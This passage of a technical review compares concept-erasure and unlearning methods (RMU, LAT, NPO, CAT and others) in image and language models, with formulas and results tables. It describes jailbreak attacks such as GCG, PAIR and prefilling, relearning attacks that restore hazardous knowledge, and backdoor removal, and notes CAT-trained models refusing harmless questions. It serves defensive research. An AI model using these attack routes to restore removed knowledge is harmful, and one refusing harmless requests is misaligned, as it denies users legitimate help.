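VisualErase starts from pairs of images, such as a nude figure and the same picture with clothes painted in. It trains the UNet to turn a noisy version of the first into the second, both with and without the prompt. A retain term keeps the model's estimates for the clothed images close to the original model's. The training does not use an attacker.

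In this method, the retain term improved image quality without weakening the protection. When Xiang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, it lowered FID from 22.0 to 14.7, and the TINA+ attack never succeeded with or without it. The choice of which part to train mattered again. Training only a small part of the layers that connect the image to the prompt gave an FID of 21.1, and TINA+ succeeded 46% of the time. Training all the attention layers lowered these figures to 14.7 and 0%. The kind of quality loss that AdvUnlearn's retain term had to repair therefore also occurs without adversarial training.

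VisualErase's perfect scores warrant some caution, because all seven attacks are older than the method and TINA+ comes from largely the same researchers. The figures also can't be compared with those from 2024, because Xiang and colleagues calculated FID from 30,000 images and replaced the nudity classifier, which often counted censored or harmless images as nude. By their measure, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AdvUnlearn only 0.7% of the time, so the 21.13% in the original tests may be too high. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) argue in *eval-unlearn* that such differences in test conditions hide the trade-offs between methods, and they have published a common test for twelve methods.

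Adversarial training can still work well on the UNet if the erasing objective changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, argue that ESD pushes the model away from a single word and leaves related ones, such as "erotic", almost untouched. AEGIS searches for an embedding near the centre of the whole group and erases with that. It uses no retain data. Instead, when an erasing step would carry the weights further from their original values, AEGIS cancels part of that movement. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 8.45% of the time at an FID of 17.43, compared with 64.79% and 19.88 for AdvUnlearn on the UNet. (The AEGIS results table prints 19.34 for AdvUnlearn, which is the figure for the text encoder.)

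Li and colleagues also tried the new target in the older methods, where it lowered attack success from 76.05% to 26.06% for ESD and from 64.79% to 5.63% for AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn's advantage over ESD was 11 points with the old target and 20 with the new one, so the protection gained from a second method depends on how the first one erases the concept. Li and colleagues give no FID for these combinations.

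Combining methods can still add protection. Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025) present *EraseFlow*, which erases concepts without adversarial training. They report that combining it with AdvUnlearn and SAFREE, a filter that works during image generation, cut the failure rate to 1%, compared with a previous best of 16%.

The remaining losses are mostly in concepts close to the erased one, which FID measures poorly. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that had trouble generating a red bus after "red car" was erased. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports about 52% accuracy on unrelated concepts after erasure with STEREO, compared with 81.1% for its own method.

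Removing nudity from an image generator may also make it worse at drawing people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, prompted models with nudity removed for ordinary pictures of a person and measured how often an image-recognition model ranked "person" above 80 unrelated labels. The share was 0.97 for the original model, 0.89 after ESD, 0.36 after AdvUnlearn and 0.11 after STEREO. In the same tests, AdvUnlearn raised FID only from 14.12 to 15.53. Human counts agreed closely with the recognition scores overall, although STEREO's images often did contain people, though badly drawn. A second recognition model ranked the methods differently, so their exact order is uncertain.

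Kim and colleagues avoided most of this loss by building the retain term from harmless words that often accompany the erased concept. Their method, ReCARE, took half an hour to train and scored 0.94 for people with an FID of 13.85. The CCE attack succeeded against it 11.14% of the time, compared with 65.45% against AdvUnlearn.

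## Latent adversarial training added to unlearning in language models

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the comparison missing from the image-generator experiments, using language models. The researchers trained one model with RMU alone and another with RMU and latent adversarial training (LAT), using the same retain term for both. They also added LAT to several other safety methods. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

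### The RMU objective

RMU works on the activations of a single layer. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be that layer's activations at token $t$ in the model being trained, and $h_0(t)$ the activations in a frozen copy of the original. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{t\in\text{forget}}\,\|h_\theta(t)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in\text{retain}}\,\|h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\|^2 .$$

In the first term, $u$ is a random vector of length 1 and $c$ sets the size of the target. The developer draws $u$ once before training and keeps it fixed, as *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* explains. Training pushes the activations for every forget text towards the same point, so the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless input whatever the text is about. The second term penalises any change in the activations for retain text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this penalty. For Zephyr-7B, Sheshadri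 and colleagues used $c=6.5$ and $\alpha=1200$.

The retain text came from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had found with their CUT method that unlearning worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text, because training on closely related text can restore the removed knowledge. But with WikiText as the retain text, no term in the loss directly protects harmless knowledge of biology or computer security.

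Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, showed that steering activations towards a random vector lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. Steering also makes it harder for an automated attack to find useful changes to a prompt. They found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers, because activations there can be larger than $c$, which stops the forget term from converging. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, fixes this by adjusting $c$ to the size of the activations.

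### Adding the attacker

LAT puts an attacker inside the model. Let $f_\theta$ be the layers before the point of attack and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. For each forget text, the attacker searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\sum_j \log P\big(t_j \,\big|\, g_\theta(f_\theta(t_{<j})+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon .$$

This loss is low when the model correctly predicts each token $t_j$ of the forget text from the tokens before it. The attacker therefore searches for a small change to the activations that makes the model produce the forgotten text again. Sheshadri and colleagues call this *targeted* LAT because the attacker tries to produce a particular unwanted output. In untargeted LAT, the attacker only tries to make the wanted behaviour fail.

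The model then trains with the perturbation in place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU-LAT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t\in\text{forget}}\,\|h_\theta(t;\delta)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in\text{retain}}\,\|h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\|^2 ,$$

where $h_\theta(t;\delta)$ is the activation at the steered layer while the attack is under way. Of the placements that Sheshadri and colleagues tried, putting $\delta$ immediately before the steered layer worked best.

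The second term has no $\delta$ because retain text contains no forgotten knowledge for the attacker to recover, and because the term is meant to preserve how the unperturbed model processes ordinary text.

LAT might reduce capability through the first term. With RMU alone, the model has to redirect the activations of the forget texts, but with LAT it also has to redirect activations within a distance $\varepsilon$ of them. The activations of some harmless text may fall within that distance.

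### Hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B

Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to RMU and to a version of gradient ascent, and measured general capability with MMLU and with AGIEval, a set of questions from exams written for people. They then tried to bring the knowledge back by relearning. They picked two examples from the forget set, trained the unlearned model on them for up to 20 steps, and recorded the highest WMDP score at steps 5, 10 and 20. All figures are percentages, and those for the unlearned models are averages of three training runs:

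| Model | MMLU | AGIEval | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | Biology after relearning | Cyber after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9 | 39.5 | 62.5 | 43.2 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 48.0 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 30.1 | 63.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient ascent and LAT | 56.6 | 32.1 | 26.9 | 29.6 | 55.4 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 59.2 | 35.8 | 31.9 | 28.4 | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| RMU and LAT | 58.0 | 33.7 | 25.0 | 24.4 | 43.0 | 31.0 |

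RMU alone lowered MMLU by 0.7 points and AGIEval by 3.7. Adding LAT lowered them by another 1.2 and 2.1 points, so LAT reduced MMLU more than RMU did. The benefit was that both WMDP scores fell to the level of guessing.

The standard errors across training runs are 0.2 to 0.6 points for these four capability scores, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the losses. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty, because Sheshadri and colleagues used 1,000 samples for each evaluation. That gives a single MMLU score a standard error of about 1.6 points, though the error in the difference between two models should be smaller.

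Adding LAT to gradient ascent appeared to improve general capability, raising MMLU by 8.6 points while lowering both WMDP scores. But Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, to keep training stable, and they mention this only when describing the LAT version. If plain gradient ascent did not get the same extra training, Alpaca could account for some or all of the gain. Even with LAT, gradient ascent scored lower on MMLU than RMU did with or without LAT.

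As in the image generator, the interaction is unknown, because no model had the adversarial training alone.

### Does LAT slow relearning?

Without LAT, relearning closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models, compared with 59.9% with LAT. These averages cover two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and RMU, and two subjects, biology and cybersecurity. For RMU alone, the scores in the table give about 52% without LAT and 42% with it.

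The percentages overstate how well LAT protected against relearning. Relearning with two examples raised the biology score of the RMU model by 18.4 points and that of the model with LAT by 18.0. On cybersecurity, both models gained 6.6 points. LAT lowered the scores before relearning, which widened the gap to the original model, so nearly the same gain closed a smaller share of that gap. The model with LAT still had lower scores after relearning.

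Even the difference in final scores is uncertain. After relearning, the biology scores with and without LAT differ by 7.3 points, but their standard errors are 7.4 points with LAT and 5.8 without it. The cybersecurity scores differ by 4.0 points and are more precise, with standard errors of 2.0 points with LAT and 1.2 without it.

### Forgetting Harry Potter

Sheshadri and colleagues also removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B-chat. Their starting method trains the model on a version of the books in which generic terms replace the distinctive names and details. A contrastive version also trains the model to be bad at predicting the original text. They then added LAT with an attacker that tries to restore the original text.

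GPT-4 gave each model's answers a familiarity score from 0 to 100 (rescaled here to 0–1) based on how much knowledge of the books they showed. The prompts included plain questions, a jailbreak, and one that contained a summary of the books.

| Model | MMLU | Plain questions | Jailbreak | Summary in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 53.3 | 46.3 | 57.5 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 45.6% | 4.2 | 6.6 | 11.6 |
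| Contrastive unlearning and LAT | 43.9% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Contrastive unlearning removed most of the model's familiarity with the books and lowered its MMLU score by 1.1 points. Adding latent adversarial training (LAT) removed much of the remaining familiarity but lowered the score by another 1.7 points. LAT helped most when the prompt contained a summary, so it is most useful here against an attacker who already knows something about the books and can remind the model of it.

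Sheshadri and colleagues also tested a variation in which adding LAT did not lower MMLU. They trained only a small set of added weights and adjusted the perturbation limit to allow larger changes in directions where activations normally vary more. MMLU rose 0.8 points, from 43.2% after contrastive unlearning to 44.0% with LAT added, but the final score was almost the same as the 43.9% in the main experiment. LAT no longer lowered the score because contrastive unlearning alone did more damage than before. The final model also retained more knowledge of the books, with a familiarity score of 11.9 when the prompt contained a summary.

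### Three methods against jailbreaks

To defend against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues combined refusal training, embedding-space adversarial training (EAT) and latent adversarial training (LAT). The attacker perturbed four layers at once to try to make the model comply with a harmful request, and the model was trained to refuse despite the perturbation.

The attacks below are PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt; prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer; and GCG, which searches for a string of tokens to add to the prompt. MT-Bench rates written answers, and its scores are rescaled here to 0–100. Compute is the number of passes through the model during training, relative to refusal training.

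| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | PAIR success | Prefilling success | GCG success | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 46.4% | 63.3 | 17.7% | 27.7% | 16.8% | – |
| Refusal training | 45.6% | 63.2 | 12.2% | 10.6% | 21.0% | 1 |
| R2D2 | 44.1% | 56.9 | 6.5% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 6,558 |
| Refusal training and EAT | 44.8% | 62.2 | 3.0% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 9 |
| Refusal training, EAT and LAT | 45.4% | 58.6 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 9 |
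| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 63.8% | 83.9 | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | – |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 83.6 | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 1 |
| Refusal training, EAT and LAT | 61.3% | 82.9 | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 9 |

On Llama-2, most of the added protection came from EAT. Adding LAT reduced the remaining attack success a little. Its effect on capability depended on the test, as it raised MMLU by 0.6 points but lowered MT-Bench by 3.6. With LAT, the model also answered slightly more harmless requests, 96.2% compared with 94.4%.

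On Llama-3, refusal training left MMLU almost unchanged, and adding EAT and LAT together lowered it by 2.6 points. Sheshadri and colleagues did not report results for a Llama-3 model with only refusal training and EAT, so it isn't clear which of the two additions caused the loss. The loss occurred even though the training penalized changes to the model's predictions on ordinary conversations, a method they had found generally preserved performance better than the fine-tuning they used on Llama-2.

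R2D2 takes enormous compute because it trains the model against strings that GCG has to find. Combining it with latent adversarial training (LAT) made training unstable, so there are no results for that pair. LAT was also hard to tune because the results depended on the data, layers and perturbation size. Stable runs required mixing in ordinary fine-tuning and handling numerical errors.

The absolute attack success rates are less reliable than the differences between methods. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some answers by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their automatic judge marked as successful had failed. A second automatic judge gave higher rates but similar differences between the methods.

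### Were the side effects minimal?

Sheshadri and colleagues describe LAT as having "minimal side effects". The MMLU losses are small compared with those from cruder unlearning methods. RMU with LAT lost 1.9 points in total, while gradient ascent alone lost 11.9.

Adding LAT caused a further capability loss of 1.2 points for RMU and 1.7 points for the Harry Potter model, in both cases more than unlearning itself had caused.

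In the same paper, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove five backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, using DPO with and without LAT. DPO largely failed on its own but succeeded with LAT. They report that LAT lowered MMLU by less than one point, which is about right for nine of their ten comparisons, but in the tenth MMLU fell from 46.4% to 44.1%.

### Latent adversarial unlearning and neighbouring knowledge

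In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, also from 2024, Yuan, Jin and colleagues developed a similar method that adds an attacker to negative preference optimisation (NPO), which adapts DPO by treating the forget text as the rejected answer. The attacker perturbs the activations at layer 4. Their models had to forget a well-known person, such as the writer Stephen King, and then answer questions about closely related subjects, which tests for damage that MMLU can easily miss.

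The results for Llama-3-8B include two versions of each method, with and without a retain term that keeps predictions close to the original model's. The first two columns measure how closely answers match the correct ones.

| Method | Forgotten subject | Neighbouring subjects | Reasoning | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 87.6 | 41.0 | 53.7 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 | 40.5 | 56.7 |
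| NPO and attacker | 15.5 | 63.3 | 39.3 | 56.8 |
| NPO with retain term | 45.4 | 77.6 | 40.9 | 54.2 |
| NPO with retain term and attacker | 19.5 | 69.4 | 41.7 | 55.3 |

The attacker made the forgetting much more thorough and barely changed reasoning or factual knowledge. But it lowered the score on neighbouring subjects by 11.8 points without the retain term and 8.2 points with it, which is consistent with the attacker forcing the model to forget everything within some distance of the target. A model trained this way to forget hazardous virology could therefore keep a stable MMLU score and still lose much of its knowledge of ordinary virology.

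Yuan and colleagues conclude that their methods have almost no effect on general capabilities, but one of their results contradicts this. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent without a retain term lowered the factual knowledge score from 61.2 to 48.7, and adding the attacker lowered it further to 28.8. With either of the two retain terms they tried, adding the attacker lowered the score by less than two points. As with the image generator, how much capability adversarial training removed depended heavily on the other terms in the objective.

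Even a random perturbation, with no search, made the model forget more than the ordinary method did. Too many search steps made the forgetting less effective. Some of the benefit may therefore require much less computation than a full attack.

### Newer ways to resist relearning

LAT trains a model against changes to its activations, but relearning changes its weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) targets weight changes directly. For weights $\theta$ and a loss $L$, it solves

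$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon),$$

so the unlearning should survive any small shift $\epsilon$ in the weights. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, argue that SAM still leaves a weakness, because it changes the model mainly in directions that relearning easily reverses.

Their argument concerns the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and are shared by many texts. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes these, and relearning on a handful of texts can change them back. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change along direction $k$ that relearning reverses after $T$ steps is roughly

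$$1-e^{-a\sigma_k^2T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in that direction and $a$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse.

Two methods exploit this. Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), an earlier method, removes them from the gradient before each update. Xiao and colleagues added both to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method similar to circuit breaking, in Llama-3.1-8B. For the relearning test, they trained each unlearned model on 80% of the forgotten material and tested it on the other 20%. The results for cybersecurity were:

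| Method | MMLU | WMDP cyber | Cyber after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU and MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU and CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU, CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

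MLP Breaking with both additions gave the best protection and lost only 0.4 points on MMLU. Relearning raised its cybersecurity score by only 5.7 points. CIR accounts for most of the saved capability. Harmless text also shares the dominant directions, which may be why leaving them unchanged protects general knowledge.

The four RMU models also show how MCU and CIR interact. Compared with RMU alone, MCU lowered MMLU by 3.5 points and CIR raised it by 11.3. Together they raised it by 11.9, which is 4.1 points more than the sum of their separate effects. They also reinforced each other's protection against relearning. MCU alone lowered the score after relearning by 0.7 points and CIR alone by 4.1, but together they lowered it by 11.3.

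RMU alone lowered MMLU by 12.3 points in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, versus 0.7 on Zephyr-7B in 2024. The models, forget sets, retain sets and settings all differ, so the capability loss from adding LAT to RMU on Zephyr-7B is a poor guide to the loss on another model. The comparison did not include LAT, so the results do not show whether it would add protection to CIR and MCU or reduce the capability those methods preserve.

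*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys unlearning methods, none of which makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer with a method that prepares for removal during pretraining. Its models have components called sinks, and switching off the Harry Potter sink suppresses knowledge of the books. In tests with adversarial prompts and with relearning, the model then behaved like one retrained without the books. As with data filtering, a developer must choose this method before pretraining.

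## Pairs of defences applied in sequence to six language models

Sheshadri and colleagues mostly combined their methods in a single training run. Developers often add a protection to a model that already has one, and Meng and colleagues tested this case with six defences. The safety defences, DPO and CAT, train the model to refuse harmful requests. The privacy defences, NPO and RMU, make it unlearn facts about particular people. The fairness defences are Unbias and the task-vector method. Unbias makes the model unlearn stereotyped associations and retain ones that contradict them. The task-vector method trains a deliberately biased copy of the model, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction.

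Each defence was applied before each of the four defences with a different goal, giving 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 across the six models: Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters, Gemma with 2 and 7 billion, and Qwen with 1.5 and 7 billion. The smaller Gemma belongs to a newer generation and scores higher on MMLU than the larger one, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size. *From Defender to Devil?* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) had already studied how a defence against one risk affects other risks. The newer study adds a second defence and measures how the first one changes.

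### Facts about invented authors

To test a privacy defence, researchers need to know exactly which private facts a model has learned and where it learned them. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes this possible by using 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each one, with details such as birthplace, parents' professions and book titles. These authors don't appear in pretraining data, so a model can learn about them only by fine-tuning on the 4,000 questions and answers. The unlearning method then has to remove what the model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors without affecting what it learned about the others. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like one trained only on the remaining authors.

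Meng and colleagues gave each model the start of a text from the forget set and compared its continuation with the true one. They scored the match with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. A score of 100% means the model reproduced the text word for word. The untreated 1B Llama scored 70.43%.

### How NPO and CAT work

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. It keeps pushing down the probability of the forget-set answers after the model has stopped giving them, and the model eventually produces gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, fixed this with NPO, which works like DPO but has only rejected answers, taken from the forget set. Let $r$ be the probability that the model in training gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The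 NPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a setting above zero. For each answer, the gradient of this loss equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

$$w=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}} .$$

At the start, $r=1$ and $w=1$, so NPO is the same as gradient ascent. With $\beta=1$, $w$ falls to 0.18 for an answer that has become ten times less likely, and to 0.02 for one that has become a hundred times less likely. Training therefore has little further effect on answers the model has already forgotten. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $w$ stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent again. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm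 of that number.

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on the invented authors with Llama-2-7B-chat and averaged each result over five training runs. When the model had to forget 20 authors, only NPO with a retain term kept most of the model's general ability and also passed their statistical test for resembling a model that had never seen those authors. Increasing the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability, but increasing it further to 5 made forgetting worse. They suggest that the retain term preserves sentence patterns, so the model gives fluent but wrong answers, as a model that had never learned the facts would.

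CAT comes from Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Each harmful request $x$ has a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The attacker takes ten steps to find a small change $\delta$ to the embeddings of the request that makes $\hat y$ more likely. The model then trains to minimise

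$$-\tfrac12\log P(y\,|\,x+\delta)\;+\;\tfrac12\log P(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)\;-\;\log P(y_u\,|\,x_u),$$

averaged over the training data. The first term moves the model towards the refusal and the second moves it away from the harmful answer. The third trains it on ordinary conversations, each with a request $x_u$ and an answer $y_u$, and these outnumber the harmful examples seven to one. In early experiments, the second term tended to dominate and the model stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues limited how far training could push the first two terms.

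Changing embeddings takes much less computation than searching for words. CAT needed 234,000 passes through the model, compared with 165.6 million for R2D2. CAT's protection varied with the attack. On Mistral-7B, it cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's only from 90.0% to 77.5%.

### MMLU after two defences

Applying one unlearning method and CAT, in either order, lowered MMLU scores by 0.09 to 2.80 points across the six models. The table shows the losses for five of them, calculated from Meng and colleagues' scores, and includes unlearning followed by DPO for comparison. Negative numbers are gains.

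| | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated score | 46.03 | 66.10 | 56.44 | 51.70 | 72.33 |
| Loss from NPO, then CAT | 2.25 | 1.83 | 2.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Loss from CAT, then NPO | 1.23 | 1.34 | 2.11 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Loss from RMU, then CAT | 2.80 | 1.69 | 2.64 | 1.62 | 1.46 |
| Loss from CAT, then RMU | 2.14 | 2.38 | 1.62 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Loss from NPO, then DPO | 1.53 | 0.70 | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
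| Loss from RMU, then DPO | 2.03 | 1.42 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.73 |

RMU followed by CAT lowered the 1B Llama's score from 46.03 to 43.23 and the 8B Llama's from 66.10 to 64.41. The difference between the models is larger relative to guessing, which scores 25. The 1B model lost 13% of its margin over guessing, and the 8B model lost 4%.

Meng and colleagues give no MMLU scores for models with a single defence, so neither the marginal cost of the later defence nor the interaction can be calculated. Their scores do allow a narrower comparison. If two models share the same first defence, the difference between their final scores is the difference between the marginal costs of the two later defences, because the missing score cancels out:

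$$(m_A-m_{A,\text{CAT}})-(m_A-m_{A,\text{DPO}})=m_{A,\text{DPO}}-m_{A,\text{CAT}},$$

where $m_A$ is the score after defence A alone. In the table, CAT cost more than DPO in nine of ten such comparisons, by an average of one point. The only exception is the 7B Qwen after RMU. Much of the loss in these stacks therefore seems to come from the choice of CAT as the safety method.

The order also seems to matter a little. In nine of the ten comparisons between the two orders, the model lost less when CAT came before unlearning, and the average difference was about 0.6 points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so chance could explain many of the individual differences, but it is less likely to explain why nearly all of them favour the same order.

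Xhonneux and colleagues measured the effect of CAT alone on other models. It lowered MMLU by 0.2 points on Llama-2-7B, 0.6 on a 2B Gemma, 2.1 on Phi-3-Mini and 3.6 on Mistral-7B. Almost all the losses from unlearning and CAT together fall within this range, so there is no sign that the losses compound, but the models and settings differ too much to rule out compounding.

Meng and colleagues found the largest MMLU loss for any pair, 3.09 points, when they applied DPO and then the task-vector method to the 8B Llama. This pair involved neither unlearning nor CAT.

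MMLU can also miss some of the harm that CAT does, because researchers usually run the test without the chat format that a deployed model uses, and a model may refuse far more often in that format. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B 5,700 MMLU questions in its chat format, the original model refused none and the version with CAT refused 217. Their other models with CAT refused between 5 and 20.

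### The relative regression rate

To measure how much of the earlier protection survives, Meng and colleagues use the *relative regression rate* (RRR). Let $R_0$ be the risk in the untreated model, $R_1$ the same risk after the first defence, and $R_2$ the same risk after both. Then

$$\text{RRR}=\frac{R_2-R_1}{R_0-R_1}.$$

A rate of 0 means that the later defence did not change the earlier protection, and a rate of 1 means that the later defence removed it completely. A rate above 1 means that the risk that the first defence targeted is greater than it was with no defence. A negative rate means that the later defence reduced that risk further.

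Take DPO followed by NPO on the 1B Llama. The untreated model gave harmful answers to 65.35% of the test prompts. DPO lowered this to 46.70%, and NPO raised it again to 50.95%. The rate is

$$\frac{50.95-46.70}{65.35-46.70}=\frac{4.25}{18.65}=0.228,$$

so unlearning the authors undid a little under a quarter of what DPO had achieved.

The rise of 4.25 points is about 17 of the 404 prompts. If the errors in the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The standard error is probably smaller because both models were tested on the same prompts, but a rise of this size is still weak evidence of a conflict in any one pair.

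More than half of the 57 conflicts in the 144 pairs occurred when a fairness defence came first:

| First defence | Conflicts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 30 | 48 |
| Privacy | 18 | 48 |
| Safety | 9 | 48 |

In 26 of the 57 conflicts, the later defence undid less than a tenth of the protection gained from the earlier one. In the other 31, or 22% of all pairs, it undid a tenth or more.

Applying CAT after debiasing produced a conflict in all 12 cases, the most consistent result. Fairness defences may look so fragile partly because of how Meng and colleagues measure them. They count how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped continuation than to one that contradicts the stereotype, and define the risk as the distance from an even split. Unlike attack success, this measure has its best value in the middle of its range, so once a model is close to an even split, almost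 any shift in either direction raises the risk.

The rate can also hide a failure of the later defence. On the 7B Qwen, applying NPO after DPO lowered the extraction score only from 81.71% to 81.53%, so the model still reproduced almost as much of what it was supposed to forget as before. The RRR for this pair covers only what happened to DPO's protection, so a developer who looked at it alone could conclude that the two defences work well together even though NPO did almost nothing. It isn't clear whether DPO made the facts harder to unlearn or this training run went wrong.

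For the same reason, the rate does not show which order is better. It measures the loss of safety when DPO is followed by NPO, and the loss of privacy when NPO is followed by DPO. A developer choosing between the two orders has to measure both risks on both finished models.

### Which conflicts are repeatable?

Meng and colleagues trained each pair once, with each method's default settings. There are no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance, and tuning might remove some conflicts, as it did for one pair in Duddu and colleagues' experiments. However, the study appeared in two versions, in May and September 2026, with different risk scores for the same defences and models. The results so far are from the September version. The May version offers a rough check on them:

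| | May | September |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in 144 pairs | 56 | 57 |
| Conflicts with fairness first | 31 | 30 |
| Conflicts with privacy first | 13 | 18 |
| Conflicts with safety first | 12 | 9 |
| Conflicts in 12 pairs of debiasing, then CAT | 11 | 12 |
| RRR for DPO, then NPO, on the 1B Llama | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The overall number of conflicts barely changed between the versions, and CAT after debiasing was harmful in both. In the May version, Unbias lowered the 8B Llama's fairness risk from 36.1% to 0.3%, and CAT then raised it to 25.3%. The rates for individual pairs are much less stable. The rate for DPO followed by NPO on the 1B Llama halved between the versions, so a developer shouldn't rely on the rate for one pair in one model.

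The May figures also show that the result can depend heavily on the model. RMU after DPO raised the 1B Llama's attack success from 53.0% to 66.3%, slightly above the untreated model's 66.0%, but on the 8B Llama it lowered attack success only from 51.5% to 50.5%. Overall, conflicts occurred in 43% of pairs on the smaller models and 35% on the larger ones. When a fairness defence came first, though, the larger models had more conflicts, at 71% compared with 58%. None of the six models has more than about 8 billion parameters, and these figures show no clear trend that could be extended to models many times larger.

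Meng and colleagues also examined the models' internals to find what caused the conflicts. In some conflicts, the later defence reversed activation changes that the earlier one depended on, and they designed a repair based on this finding.

### What CAT does to learned facts

The developer who wants to combine unlearning with adversarial training can take some comfort from the May results. The table shows how much of the text about the invented authors each model reproduced:

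| Extraction score | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 70.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 19.0% | 83.9% |
| NPO | 6.3% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| NPO, then CAT | 10.4% | 15.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.8% |
| RMU | 3.7% | 5.1% | 15.1% | 4.6% | 10.2% | 13.5% |
| RMU, then CAT | 10.3% | 5.6% | 12.5% | 4.1% | 7.2% | 9.3% |

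CAT raised the score in seven of the twelve cases, but never by more than 6.6 points, so most of the unlearning remained. When CAT was applied first, unlearning lowered attack success in eight of the twelve cases and raised it by at most 6.4 points in the others. These attack figures come from a fixed set of prompts, and an attacker who adapts to the finished model might do better. Facts about the authors are also much easier to unlearn than hazardous biology, because a model learns them in one short round of fine-tuning, while its knowledge of biology comes from many documents throughout pretraining.

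Results in the appendix of the September version make the effect of combining defences harder to interpret, because CAT without unlearning also lowered the extraction score in all six models, even though its training objective includes nothing about the authors. In the 1B Llama, the score fell from 70.43% to 13.55%.

The model may simply have lost something it had learned, although this could count as extra privacy with no drawback if the authors were real people. Seven of every eight examples in CAT's training are ordinary conversations, and training on them could have overwritten facts from the earlier fine-tuning. If a company had fine-tuned a model in the same way on facts about its own products, adding CAT might make the model forget them. MMLU wouldn't reveal the loss, because it has no questions about the products.

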